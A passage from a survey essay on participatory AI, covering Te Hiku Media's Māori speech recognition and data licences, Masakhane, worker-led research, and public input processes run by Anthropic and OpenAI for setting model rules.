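| Is it a one-off or a longer engagement? | Four or five sessions and a workshop over a year, though 8 of the 23 participants left early |
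| Can participants change earlier decisions? | They could revise their own weights, but the researchers had chosen the factors |
| What do participants own, and how do they benefit? | They received $10 an hour and some influence over where food went |

Many of the 17 questions ask what the organisers will do, for example to build trust or reduce power imbalances. A well-meaning team can answer these with a list of good intentions. That is harder to do for the questions about whether people can reject the tool, what they own and whether they can withdraw without harm.

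### What 80 projects left open

Delgado and colleagues rated 80 papers about participatory AI projects on a scale from consulting people, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. They gave each paper separate ratings for why and how people took part, who they were and what they could influence.

| What the projects did | Number out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants influence the user interface | 80 |
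| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Collected preferences or values, for example by survey or role-play | 68 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved participants in setting the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took participants' views on the model itself, such as what data it should consider | 8 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |
| Let participants rule out using AI | 0 |

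The zero may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues chose papers. They looked only for papers about designing an AI system, so they would have missed a project that ended because residents rejected AI. This limit is less likely to explain the other figures, which show that people could usually influence how a system presented its answers but seldom how it arrived at them.

Their 12 interviews help to explain this. They spoke to seven academics, three people in industry, one at a non-profit organisation and one in the public sector. Many interviewees wanted to give people more influence but lacked the time or money. Academics had to publish quickly, and company researchers had to fit their work to business targets. One person in industry admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation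 can be worse than none, because it may exploit people or replace something better.

Teams often saved time by using proxies. Teachers stood in for children, and technology companies asked employees from a particular background to speak for everybody who shared it. Some teams trained models to vote on people's behalf, as in Pittsburgh, where the food charity's clients had human proxies and everyone else had algorithmic ones. An advantage of a model is that it can vote a hundred times a day. But people's priorities can change, sometimes while they are still training the model, and its votes will still reflect the old ones.

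In another 2023 study, *Going Public*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about participation in commercial AI labs. Most saw participation as a way to make AI benefit society, but said that it was expensive, that scattered individuals or teams did it, and that companies had little incentive to be open about it. It was also hard to decide whom to involve when a system had no single intended use. Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power over decisions. Twelve interviews were too few to show how common each problem was, but the findings agree with what Delgado and colleagues heard from people in industry.

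This section describes the field up to 2023. Mushkani's later atlas includes many more community-led projects, but still few in which participation extended to the model itself.

### The histories these papers tell

The early papers on participatory AI include little about where participation came from. Lee and colleagues write that participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their jobs. Sloane and colleagues date it to the 1970s and describe workers designing technology together for "corporate settings". Neither account mentions trade unions. Leaving them out makes participation look like a method that designers offer to workers, although in Norway a union had asked for the research.

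Sloane and colleagues point to foreign aid, where they think participation has relied on "manufactured consent" and colonial structures of power. Birhane and colleagues give the broadest account. They explain that the Scandinavian projects helped unions to bargain, and cite Lugard, Arnstein, Freire and Chambers as well as the critics of participation in aid. But their references leave out Fals Borda, Lewin and Collier, along with the treaties on consulting Indigenous peoples. Their colonial history therefore relies on Lugard, although Collier, unlike Lugard, has a documented link to later participatory methods.

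## Language technology and research run by communities and workers, 2018–2026

Two of the projects that Birhane and colleagues describe were started by people who wanted computers to handle their own languages. One belongs to a Māori radio station in New Zealand, which restricts who may use its recordings. The other is Masakhane, an African volunteer network that shares its data openly. In both, the speakers chose the problem and built the models themselves. Participants seldom did this in the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

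### A radio station in Kaitāia

Te Hiku Media has broadcast in Māori from Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, since December 1990. It belongs collectively to five local tribes. Governments had suppressed the language for decades, and the number of speakers fell quickly in the first half of the twentieth century. The station's staff interviewed elders on air and recorded important community meetings. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) recounts that by 2017 the staff had digitised thousands of hours of audio. Transcribing it by hand was so slow that they decided to teach a computer to do it.

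A speech recognition model learns from recordings matched with their text. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku first explained its purpose to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. Te Hiku also needed recordings from children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so in 2018 it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech.

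Te Hiku attributes this response to trust. The station had served these communities for nearly thirty years, and it promised to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. It also treats a recording as part of a relationship with the speaker and the speaker's ancestors. This is the station's own explanation, but an outsider probably could not have collected so much so quickly.

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the station's training data then grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the model's word error rate fell from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. This rate is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript.

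A new version of the model then scored better but had a serious fault. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakamua* for *whakamua* ("forward"). Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, roughly "dance front".

An average error rate can hide a fault like this. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 words, the old model misses 60 words when the speaker changes. The new model misses only 20, but garbles 10 dialect words, each of which counts as one wrong word and one extra word. It makes 40 errors instead of 60, so its error rate is 4 per cent rather than 6, even though it transcribes local elders less accurately.

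Te Hiku's two or three language specialists caught the spelling fault by reading the transcripts, and the station withheld the model. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to connect the sound "h" too strongly with the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that switched between languages. This fixed the spelling and also improved the overall score. The specialists had accepted a smaller error because the resulting sentences were still grammatical.

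The decision to hold the model back is an unusually clear case of participation in developing a model, which is rare even in Mushkani's atlas. The specialists had a say in the training data and could stop a release. But they were Te Hiku's own staff, so the 2,500 volunteers depended on them to notice problems.

### The licence, clause by clause

Te Hiku refused to hand its recordings to outside companies. It argued that selling or sharing them would let people with no connection to the language shape its future. It says it looks after the recordings for the people they came from, rather than owning them. The Māori word for this guardianship is *kaitiakitanga*, and the station has written several Kaitiakitanga licences.

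Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which other programs send in audio and get text back. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers its transcription website. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the uses that the first of these prohibits. Together with the licence for the recordings themselves, they work as follows:

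| Subject | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tools | Te Hiku remains their guardian | Users get access to a model but no share in it |
| Access to the interface | Users' intentions must fit Māori customs and values, and they must sign a binding agreement | Te Hiku can turn applicants away |
| Prohibited uses | Surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech | A customer cannot use the transcripts to train a rival model |
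| Data that users send in | Whoever submitted the data remains its guardian | Te Hiku gains no claim to a customer's archive |
| Improving the model | Guardians may offer their data if their own customs allow it | Te Hiku needs permission to train on it |
| Benefits | Any benefit goes back to the source of the data | Te Hiku reinvests it in the language |
| Changes | Te Hiku can revise the licence | Terms may change after a user has signed up |

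Suppose another tribe's radio station uploads a 1995 interview with an elder to Te Hiku's website. The website returns a transcript, and the station remains the guardian of the interview. Te Hiku cannot train on the recording if the station's elders object. Google's terms of service, by contrast, gave the company the right to create new works from whatever people uploaded, and Te Hiku thought this might include training Google's models.

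The licence is vague in places. A software company cannot easily tell in advance whether its intentions fit Māori values, and Te Hiku decides whether they do. This gives the station a lot of discretion, though any company that sells access to a model can also refuse customers and rewrite its terms.

The licences are a practical form of Indigenous data sovereignty, a people's authority to decide how data from or about them is collected, held and used, wherever it is stored. "Data sovereignty" can also mean that data falls under the laws of the country where it is stored. In that sense, Māori recordings on a server in Auckland fall under the authority of the New Zealand state.

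The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the best-known statement of the idea, the CARE principles, in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It was a response to the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A scientist could fully comply with FAIR by publishing a tribe's recordings for anyone to download. Under CARE, the tribe should also benefit, decide who may use the recordings, and be able to hold researchers to account. "Authority to control" is similar to the free, prior and informed consent that Indigenous peoples have sought over dams and mines, but it applies to data.

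The CARE principles are not law. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. A Kaitiakitanga licence is therefore enforceable mainly as a contract, which binds the people who sign it.

### Companies that never signed

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori. That is 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in ten days.

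Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, on the blog of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. Willison (2023), in *8th February 2023*, quotes their main questions about such models, which begin with "where did they get their indigenous data from". They also asked who gave the developers the right to build on the data and release the result for anyone to use.

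In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori to clarify how their data could be used, then retraining Whisper without the language. The first reply pointed out that the request had been posted under the English-only version. Retraining was a reasonable request, because a trained model does not store each recording in a separate place where engineers could delete it. But a new version would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

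OpenAI took value from Māori speech to build Whisper without giving Māori a say, which was extractive whether or not it was also colonial. The colonial argument is strongest in explaining why the recordings matter so much. Government policy helped make fluent speakers scarce, and a company that had nothing to do with that policy could now influence how their grandchildren learn the language. Whisper's defenders could answer that OpenAI gave the model away, so a Māori teacher could use it without asking permission. Te Hiku's licence already addresses this argument, stating that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from free software.

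Licences did not stop other companies either. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now answer fluently in Māori, using material that companies scraped without permission. Copyright may give the owner of a recording a claim, but it does not protect a language or give a tribe collective rights. To sue, the owner would also have to find out what a company had copied.

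Keeping the recordings where scrapers cannot reach them protects them better. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) advised other language communities to avoid free platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. In 2021 Te Hiku released an app that lets listeners hear Māori radio stations across the country while each station controls its own material. But a station that wants to revive a language has to let people hear it. About 84 per cent of the members of Te Hiku's five tribes live outside the far north, so most of them can only hear their own dialect online. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* itself warns that hiding knowledge from outsiders may also keep it from the people it belongs to.

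It is therefore hard to test whether Te Hiku's refusal left Māori poorly served. Speakers got fluent chatbots anyway because companies found other data. Te Hiku's own model reaches 92 per cent accuracy in Māori and 82 per cent in bilingual speech. The chatbots write the standard language of schools and national television, so speakers of regional dialects may still need something like Te Hiku's model. Refusal probably most hinders small developers who ask for permission and have to wait, while a large company that doesn't ask can go ahead.

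### Who pays for a Māori model, and who speaks for it

Much of the money for Te Hiku's work has come from the New Zealand state, part of it through legal claims under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Māori and the British Crown. In 1986 a tribunal agreed that the Māori language was a *taonga*, or treasure, and later claims concerned Māori rights to the radio spectrum. According to Mahelona, a claim over the 4G mobile spectrum paid for Te Hiku's speech recognition research. By 2022 the station listed $15 million in funding among its achievements.

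Money from a treaty claim is more secure than a grant because its recipients have a right to it, but Te Hiku also depends on grants. Its Papa Reo project won government funding in 2019, and Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a seven-year project, the only one of its kind not led by a university. That funding must now be close to its end, and the government could decide not to renew it even if it admires the project.

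A newer project at the University of Waikato has a smaller budget. Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings by one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. Its word error rate is 6.78 per cent. In a test, 68 fluent speakers correctly told synthetic recordings from real ones 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Google paid for some of the work without asking for a share in it, which let the team pay Katipa. A New Zealand company donated the hosting and computing for a year.

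The voice legally belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the wider group whose ancestors handed it down. He is discussing guardianship with her three tribes and hopes that each will eventually have its own language model. Te Hiku, by contrast, has trustees who represent its five tribes, and a meeting of elders and other native speakers set its direction in 2013. But its volunteers came from around the country, so the guardians in the far north also look after the voices of people from other tribes. Those volunteers agreed to this, though their tribes may want their own say later.

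Māori leaders are also seeking protection at the national level. In October 2025, a body working for tribal leaders published a framework for Māori data in AI and urged government agencies to adopt it (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* calls Māori data sovereignty "foundational" to any national approach. Neither the framework nor the Commission's document binds companies abroad. In June 2026, Husband's *Digital Colonisation 2.0* reported that Māori experts were still calling for stronger protections.

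### Masakhane

The problem for Masakhane's founders was that researchers had mostly ignored African languages, so translation programs handled them badly or not at all. Keeping data private would have done little to change that.

The network began in 2019, and more than 400 people from over 20 countries joined its online community. Anyone could take part, and people moved between roles. One volunteer might write or collect text in a language, while others translated it, checked and organised the data, trained a model or judged the results. A translator could learn to train a model from shared code. Meeting agendas were public, and members voted on them.

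Their 2020 paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, published 46 benchmarks, mostly for translation from English into 39 African languages. A benchmark consists of data and a score that other researchers can try to beat. Speakers also judged the translations for about a third of the languages, which mattered because an automatic score can miss an error that any speaker would notice.

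Nearly fifty participants signed the paper, including people without formal training in research. Peasants in Colombia, by contrast, had supplied much of the material for histories that Fals Borda wrote. But the volunteers needed free time, an internet connection and usually good English or French, so many speakers of the 39 languages could not easily have joined. A benchmark is also only a starting point, since a model with a published score can still be of little use to a nurse.

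Masakhane also had trouble with consent over data. Much of its training text came from JW300, a collection of translations that researchers had copied from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. The site's terms did not allow this, the organisation refused permission when asked, and the collection went offline. The volunteers wanted to help neglected languages and did not plan to sell anything, but they relied on scraped text, much as OpenAI did. The case shows that a rights holder can sometimes enforce its terms, at least when people ask for permission.

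Later African projects have collected more of their own data. In 2025 African Next Voices, funded by the Gates Foundation, released about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Because the release is open, the richest technology companies can use the recordings for free, just as a student in Kano can.

Two newer licences are meant to distinguish between these users. The Nwulite Obodo licence, from lawyers at the University of Pretoria, gives people in developing countries easy access, while users in rich countries are expected to offer the community something in return. Under the Esethu licence, which researchers from the South African company Lelapa AI helped to create, companies from outside Africa are asked to pay for commercial use, and the income is meant to fund more data collection. The first dataset under the Esethu licence consists of recordings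 in isiXhosa.

Such terms are fairer than free access for everybody if companies obey them. Somebody has to decide whether, for example, the Nairobi office of an American company counts as African, and somebody has to pay for a lawyer when a company breaks the terms. Like Te Hiku's licence, they work best with companies that want a good relationship with the community or fear a lawsuit.

### Workers who study their own work

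Speakers of a language can sometimes withhold their recordings, but people who label data for AI companies can less easily refuse the work because they need the pay. Most, like the workers who checked ImageNet's pictures, have no say in what they label. In 2024, the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues in Berlin and elsewhere launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, which invites data labellers and content moderators to research their own working conditions.

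The project adapts a questionnaire of about a hundred questions that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, but here the workers choose what to investigate and how to present it, with support from trained researchers. They interview colleagues and publish the results under their own names as essays, podcasts, films and comics. Fasica Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian journalist who had moderated posts about the war in Tigray from an office in Nairobi, wrote about trauma and drug dependency among moderators there.

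This is participatory action research in a fairly strict sense. It comes close to Delmos Jones's standard that the group itself should choose the questions. Moderators may also tell a former colleague things they would not tell a visiting academic, particularly when they have signed confidentiality agreements and are afraid to talk. The academics still started the project, found the money and invited the participants. The accounts are good evidence of what happened to particular workers, but they cannot show how common those experiences are.

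Research alone does not give workers power over an employer, who can read a report and change nothing. In Norway, the metalworkers' union could take its findings into negotiations. Moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, before the inquiry began. If unions like theirs win recognition, they could also use such research in negotiations. If they don't, an outsourcing company can move its contract to another country.

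### Teachers auditing AI in Hawaiʻi

Most people encounter AI only after a company has built it, and many cannot avoid it at work. Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and the state encourages teachers to use AI. In March 2025, Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two elementary schools on Oʻahu to design tools for auditing AI, which means checking its output for faults (*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, 2026).

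The researchers showed the teachers real output from ChatGPT and Gemini. In one example, a simulated Captain Cook described his voyages to Hawaiʻi as feats of navigation. Another was a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds about three children picking pineapples, a crop that many Hawaiians associate with colonial plantations. The puzzle was also faulty, since one child would have to pick 4.8 pineapples. The teachers then sketched tools to help them spot such problems.

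Half of the teachers had already come across biased output. Their complaints included invented facts, shallow stereotypes, and Hawaiian culture shown as a thing of the past. They proposed three kinds of tool:

- One would trace the sources behind an answer, including who had taught the author. Several versions of a traditional story may be legitimate, so a teacher needs to know whose version it is.
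- Another would show which points of view an answer contains and which it leaves out.
- The last would let teachers and pupils flag a suspicious passage.

The teachers disagreed about who should run such a system. One workshop wanted state education officials to oversee it, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. They also disagreed about its faults. Most found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some in the second workshop did not "see it being biased". That group had also never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that an AI image had got wrong. If the designers had counted votes, newcomers from the mainland could have outvoted people who knew the culture. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people with cultural knowledge, but this leaves open who decides which people have it.

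The workshops led the researchers to drop their plan for a general auditing tool, which they concluded would oversimplify local knowledge. They published a design but built no tool. Teachers who opposed AI may have stayed away, and the study included no pupils or cultural practitioners. Two of its nine authors are Native Hawaiian, but outsiders ran the workshops and analysed the transcripts.

An audit also has no direct effect on the model. The teachers seldom talked about making OpenAI or Google improve their products. They wanted to know whether a lesson was good enough to use, and whether to use AI at all. Making these judgments gives them some power in the classroom and spares them unpaid quality control for a company.

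### Artists and a borrowed model

The Beyond Bias workshops let people adjust a model as well as judge it. Gooey.AI, a company that makes AI tools, and Goethe-Institut India started the project in March 2025. Prasad, Singh and Simmons (2026) report in *Beyond Bias* that it held nine workshops with more than 200 artists and other participants. Representatives of cultural institutions wrote an open manifesto asking model makers for transparency and fair pay.

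Participants found that commercial image models produced generic pictures of palaces when asked for Mughal miniatures, a detailed style of Indian court painting. They collected their own images and used them to train Flux, an existing image model, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model consists largely of grids of numbers. LoRA leaves an original grid *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, training on the participants' images sets only 96,000 numbers, about 1 per cent as many.

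This makes training feasible in a workshop, and it can change a picture's style greatly. Participants produced miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. They thought their versions captured details the commercial models had missed. But they were judging their own work, and one of the study's three authors works for Gooey.AI. In a stronger test, experts in miniature painting would have compared the images without knowing which model had made each one.

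The participants decided what to add to the model but had no influence over the 9 million numbers in *W*. Many of them pointed out this limit themselves, because the commercial models they depended on were trained on undisclosed data. At a workshop in London, participants could choose whether to share their images for training future models. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the people whose images were used to train the original models had the same choice.

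## Public participation run by AI companies and government agencies, 2016–2026

In 2023, two years before the Beyond Bias workshops, the AI company Anthropic asked about a thousand members of the public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and let their input influence how it trained one of its models.

Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation. Developers often teach a chatbot how to behave by paying people to compare pairs of answers. The model learns from thousands of these choices, but it is hard to tell what values they reflect. Anthropic also used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles, the "constitution", and the chatbot learns from those comparisons. CIP thought this method suited public input because people outside the company could understand the principles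 and suggest others.

### From a survey to a set of rules

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow the researchers to balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. That leaves 42 per cent who had not, and an employer or a benefits office can use AI on people who have never heard of it.

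In *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), Anthropic reports that the invitation to participants read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements as examples and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. The examples included one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should protect free speech. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

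The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. The removed statements included one that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way of doing.

Polis sorted the voters by their voting patterns into a group of 708 people and a group of 386. (These add up to 1,094, slightly more than the stated sample.) For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They used this score, which they call group-aware consensus, so that a large group could not simply outvote a small one. Two invented statements show the effect:

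| Statement | Agreement in the group of 708 | Agreement in the group of 386 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should keep its answers short" | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| "The AI should never discuss religion" | 98% | 65% | 86% | 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64 |

Both statements are equally popular overall, but only the one about short answers would have become a rule, because the cut-off was 0.723. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to reduce the risk that training would go wrong. They acknowledge that no cut-off was uniquely correct.

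The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike and are numerous enough for Polis to treat them as a group. A sample of a thousand American adults would include roughly ten to thirty Native Americans. Polis would probably divide them between the two large groups, and a statement could pass even if every one of them opposed it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the process is a kind of majority rule, so people who disagreed with the principles would have to live with them too.

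Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

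The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. People who compared their answers found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

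Another test compared the models' political opinions with those of Americans. The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial AI, and a model that followed this rule would sound less like most of them. However, the public's model was more likely to answer questions of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused.

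These differences suggest that the public's rules had some effect. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules, which is often the hardest part of applying them.

### What Anthropic decided alone

The participants' votes determined which of the remaining statements scored highest. Anthropic and CIP decided who could take part, which examples participants saw first, which proposals were irrelevant, how many rules to keep and how to word them. The organisers did not ask whether Anthropic should build the chatbot, what data it should be trained on or who should profit from it, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result.

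In the model card for Claude 3, a technical description published in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment to Claude's constitution. One principle is not much from a list of 95 ideas, although about half of them were already in Anthropic's constitution.

There is less public evidence of what Anthropic did with the public's rules in 2025 and 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a technical survey, finds clear evidence that major AI companies have explored democratic ways of setting their models' values, but says these efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted".

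### OpenAI and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow within the limits of the law. Nearly a thousand teams applied.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the ten teams learned. Many found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, so the results of a single vote may soon be out of date. Some found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions in Tagalog and other Filipino languages but had trouble transcribing them, because tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked less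 well in those languages.

The teams also found some agreement on divisive subjects. One team produced guidelines for AI assistants, including on vaccine information, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

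OpenAI then set up its own team to collect public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya and Mexico. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English. The study was about the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but participants did not read it. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time.

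This is weaker support for the Model Spec than the figure suggests. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers and used its own model to determine what the Model Spec required. OpenAI warns that a different model might have ranked the answers differently. Researchers and AI models turned the areas of disagreement into proposed changes to the Model Spec, but nobody showed participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views.

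OpenAI staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on a commercial website, gives the main decisions. OpenAI made it clearer that its models may write political material for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to be allowed to tailor such material more closely, but OpenAI refused. It postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

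OpenAI's refusal is defensible because it had reason to think about the risk of a campaign sending a million different political messages, each written for its recipient. A person judging a single message has little reason to consider that. But participants who disagreed with OpenAI's decision had nobody to appeal to.

OpenAI continued this work in 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that records the reasons behind people's preferences, so that other researchers can see why a crowd preferred an answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback. It also lists other sources, such as internal testing, safety policy and new products. Staff from across the company approve the final text, so this is consultation in the strict sense. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches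 the same conclusion about several other studies that collected people's preferences for language models.

### A model with no particular community

Part of the difficulty is that Claude and ChatGPT are general-purpose models, which developers train once on broad data and people then use for many tasks. Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, point out that participatory AI projects have usually dealt with one application and a defined group of people. The food charity in Pittsburgh could list its donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, but OpenAI cannot list everyone ChatGPT affects. The same model might help a nurse write up her notes and a landlord draft an eviction letter, and her patients and his tenants would have different worries about it.

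An organiser who consults all these people at once has to ask very general questions and is likely to get general answers. Few people object to a rule that AI should be respectful, but that rule gives a developer little help with eviction letters. Suresh and colleagues conclude that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model that is supposed to suit every use.

They propose dividing participation between three layers:

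| Layer | What it contains | What people could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | Very little, because its uses are too varied |
| Subfloor | Shared data, tools and rules for one field, such as clinical care, finance or journalism | The standards that every application in the field should meet |
| Surface | One application, such as a hospital's note-taking system | Whether and how people use it there |

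In clinical care, for example, patients' groups and nurses might agree on a set of tests for medical advice and on decisions that no model should make by itself. Hospitals could avoid much repeated work by all using the same tests, and each hospital's patients would only have to discuss what was particular to their own system.

Participation can be very specific when a model has one purpose in one city. *The urban right to AI* describes a two-year project in Montreal in which researchers and 30 community organisations adapted an existing image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. The organisations defined 634 concepts, from which the project derived six criteria. The resulting dataset contains 37,710 comparisons between images. In a later workshop with residents, 700 judgments favoured the adapted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The large neutral share suggests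 that even a well-prepared local project may change less than its organisers hope.

The layers also leave the developer in control of the foundation. A hospital can test a model and decline to use it, but cannot change what the developer trained it on. If most hospitals depend on two or three developers, a hospital that declines a model may have few alternatives.

### Participation without a right to it

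Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that the main problem is that people can participate only for as long as developers want them to. They use the idea of domination from political philosophy, which means being subject to somebody's arbitrary power. The subjects of a kind dictator may live well, but they have no guarantee that the dictator will stay kind. Similarly, a company that runs a generous consultation can leave its critics out of the next one, ignore the results or stop holding consultations.

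By this argument, a good outcome does not make the relationship acceptable. Anthropic could remove the disability principle from Claude's constitution, and the people who voted for the principle would have no grounds for complaint. Maas and Moreno Inglés say participation needs "teeth", meaning legal rights that do not depend on the developer's goodwill.

Maas and Moreno Inglés defend their position against the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions. He thinks it is justified despite these drawbacks where an institution coerces people or pervasively affects their lives. A court does so whether or not it uses AI, so he thinks the case for democratic control applies to the court rather than to the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is now so embedded in medicine, finance and the law that people cannot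 opt out of it, which they consider coercion in a broader sense.

The reply uses the word much more broadly than usual. People can't opt out of electricity either, and most countries deal with that through regulators and legislatures, without involving customers in the design of power stations. The argument is strongest where a public agency uses AI to make decisions about people, and much weaker for a chatbot that people choose to use.

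Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that the European Union's AI Act mostly leaves stakeholder involvement to developers' discretion. They would prefer the law to require an independent person or body to take part in the design process, suggest whom to include and check that developers took participants' views into account. Developers would have to disclose those views and their own response to them, and participants could contest this. Maas and Moreno Inglés also suggest exploring other forms of ownership, such as co-operatives.

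Maas and Moreno Inglés propose an independent party but do not explain who would appoint it. Workers elected Norway's data shop stewards, who had a comparable job. If the developer appointed the independent party, that party might be no more independent than the anthropologists whom companies paid to study Indigenous communities in Colombia.

### Where people have had a part

Mushkani's atlas records the stages at which people took part in its 131 projects. A project can count towards more than one stage:

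| Stage | Projects with documented participation |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Anthropic's experiment was therefore rare in using the public's rules to train an actual model. Unlike most projects in the atlas, however, it did not let participants help frame the problem. The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, so it is a poor guide to what companies do.

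The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. Mushkani warns against reading the atlas as a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and they favoured projects with a website, a funder that required reports or a communications department. A neighbourhood group that kept its minutes on paper in Portuguese would probably be missing. The atlas gives an end date for only 29 projects, so it cannot show how long people usually keep their influence.

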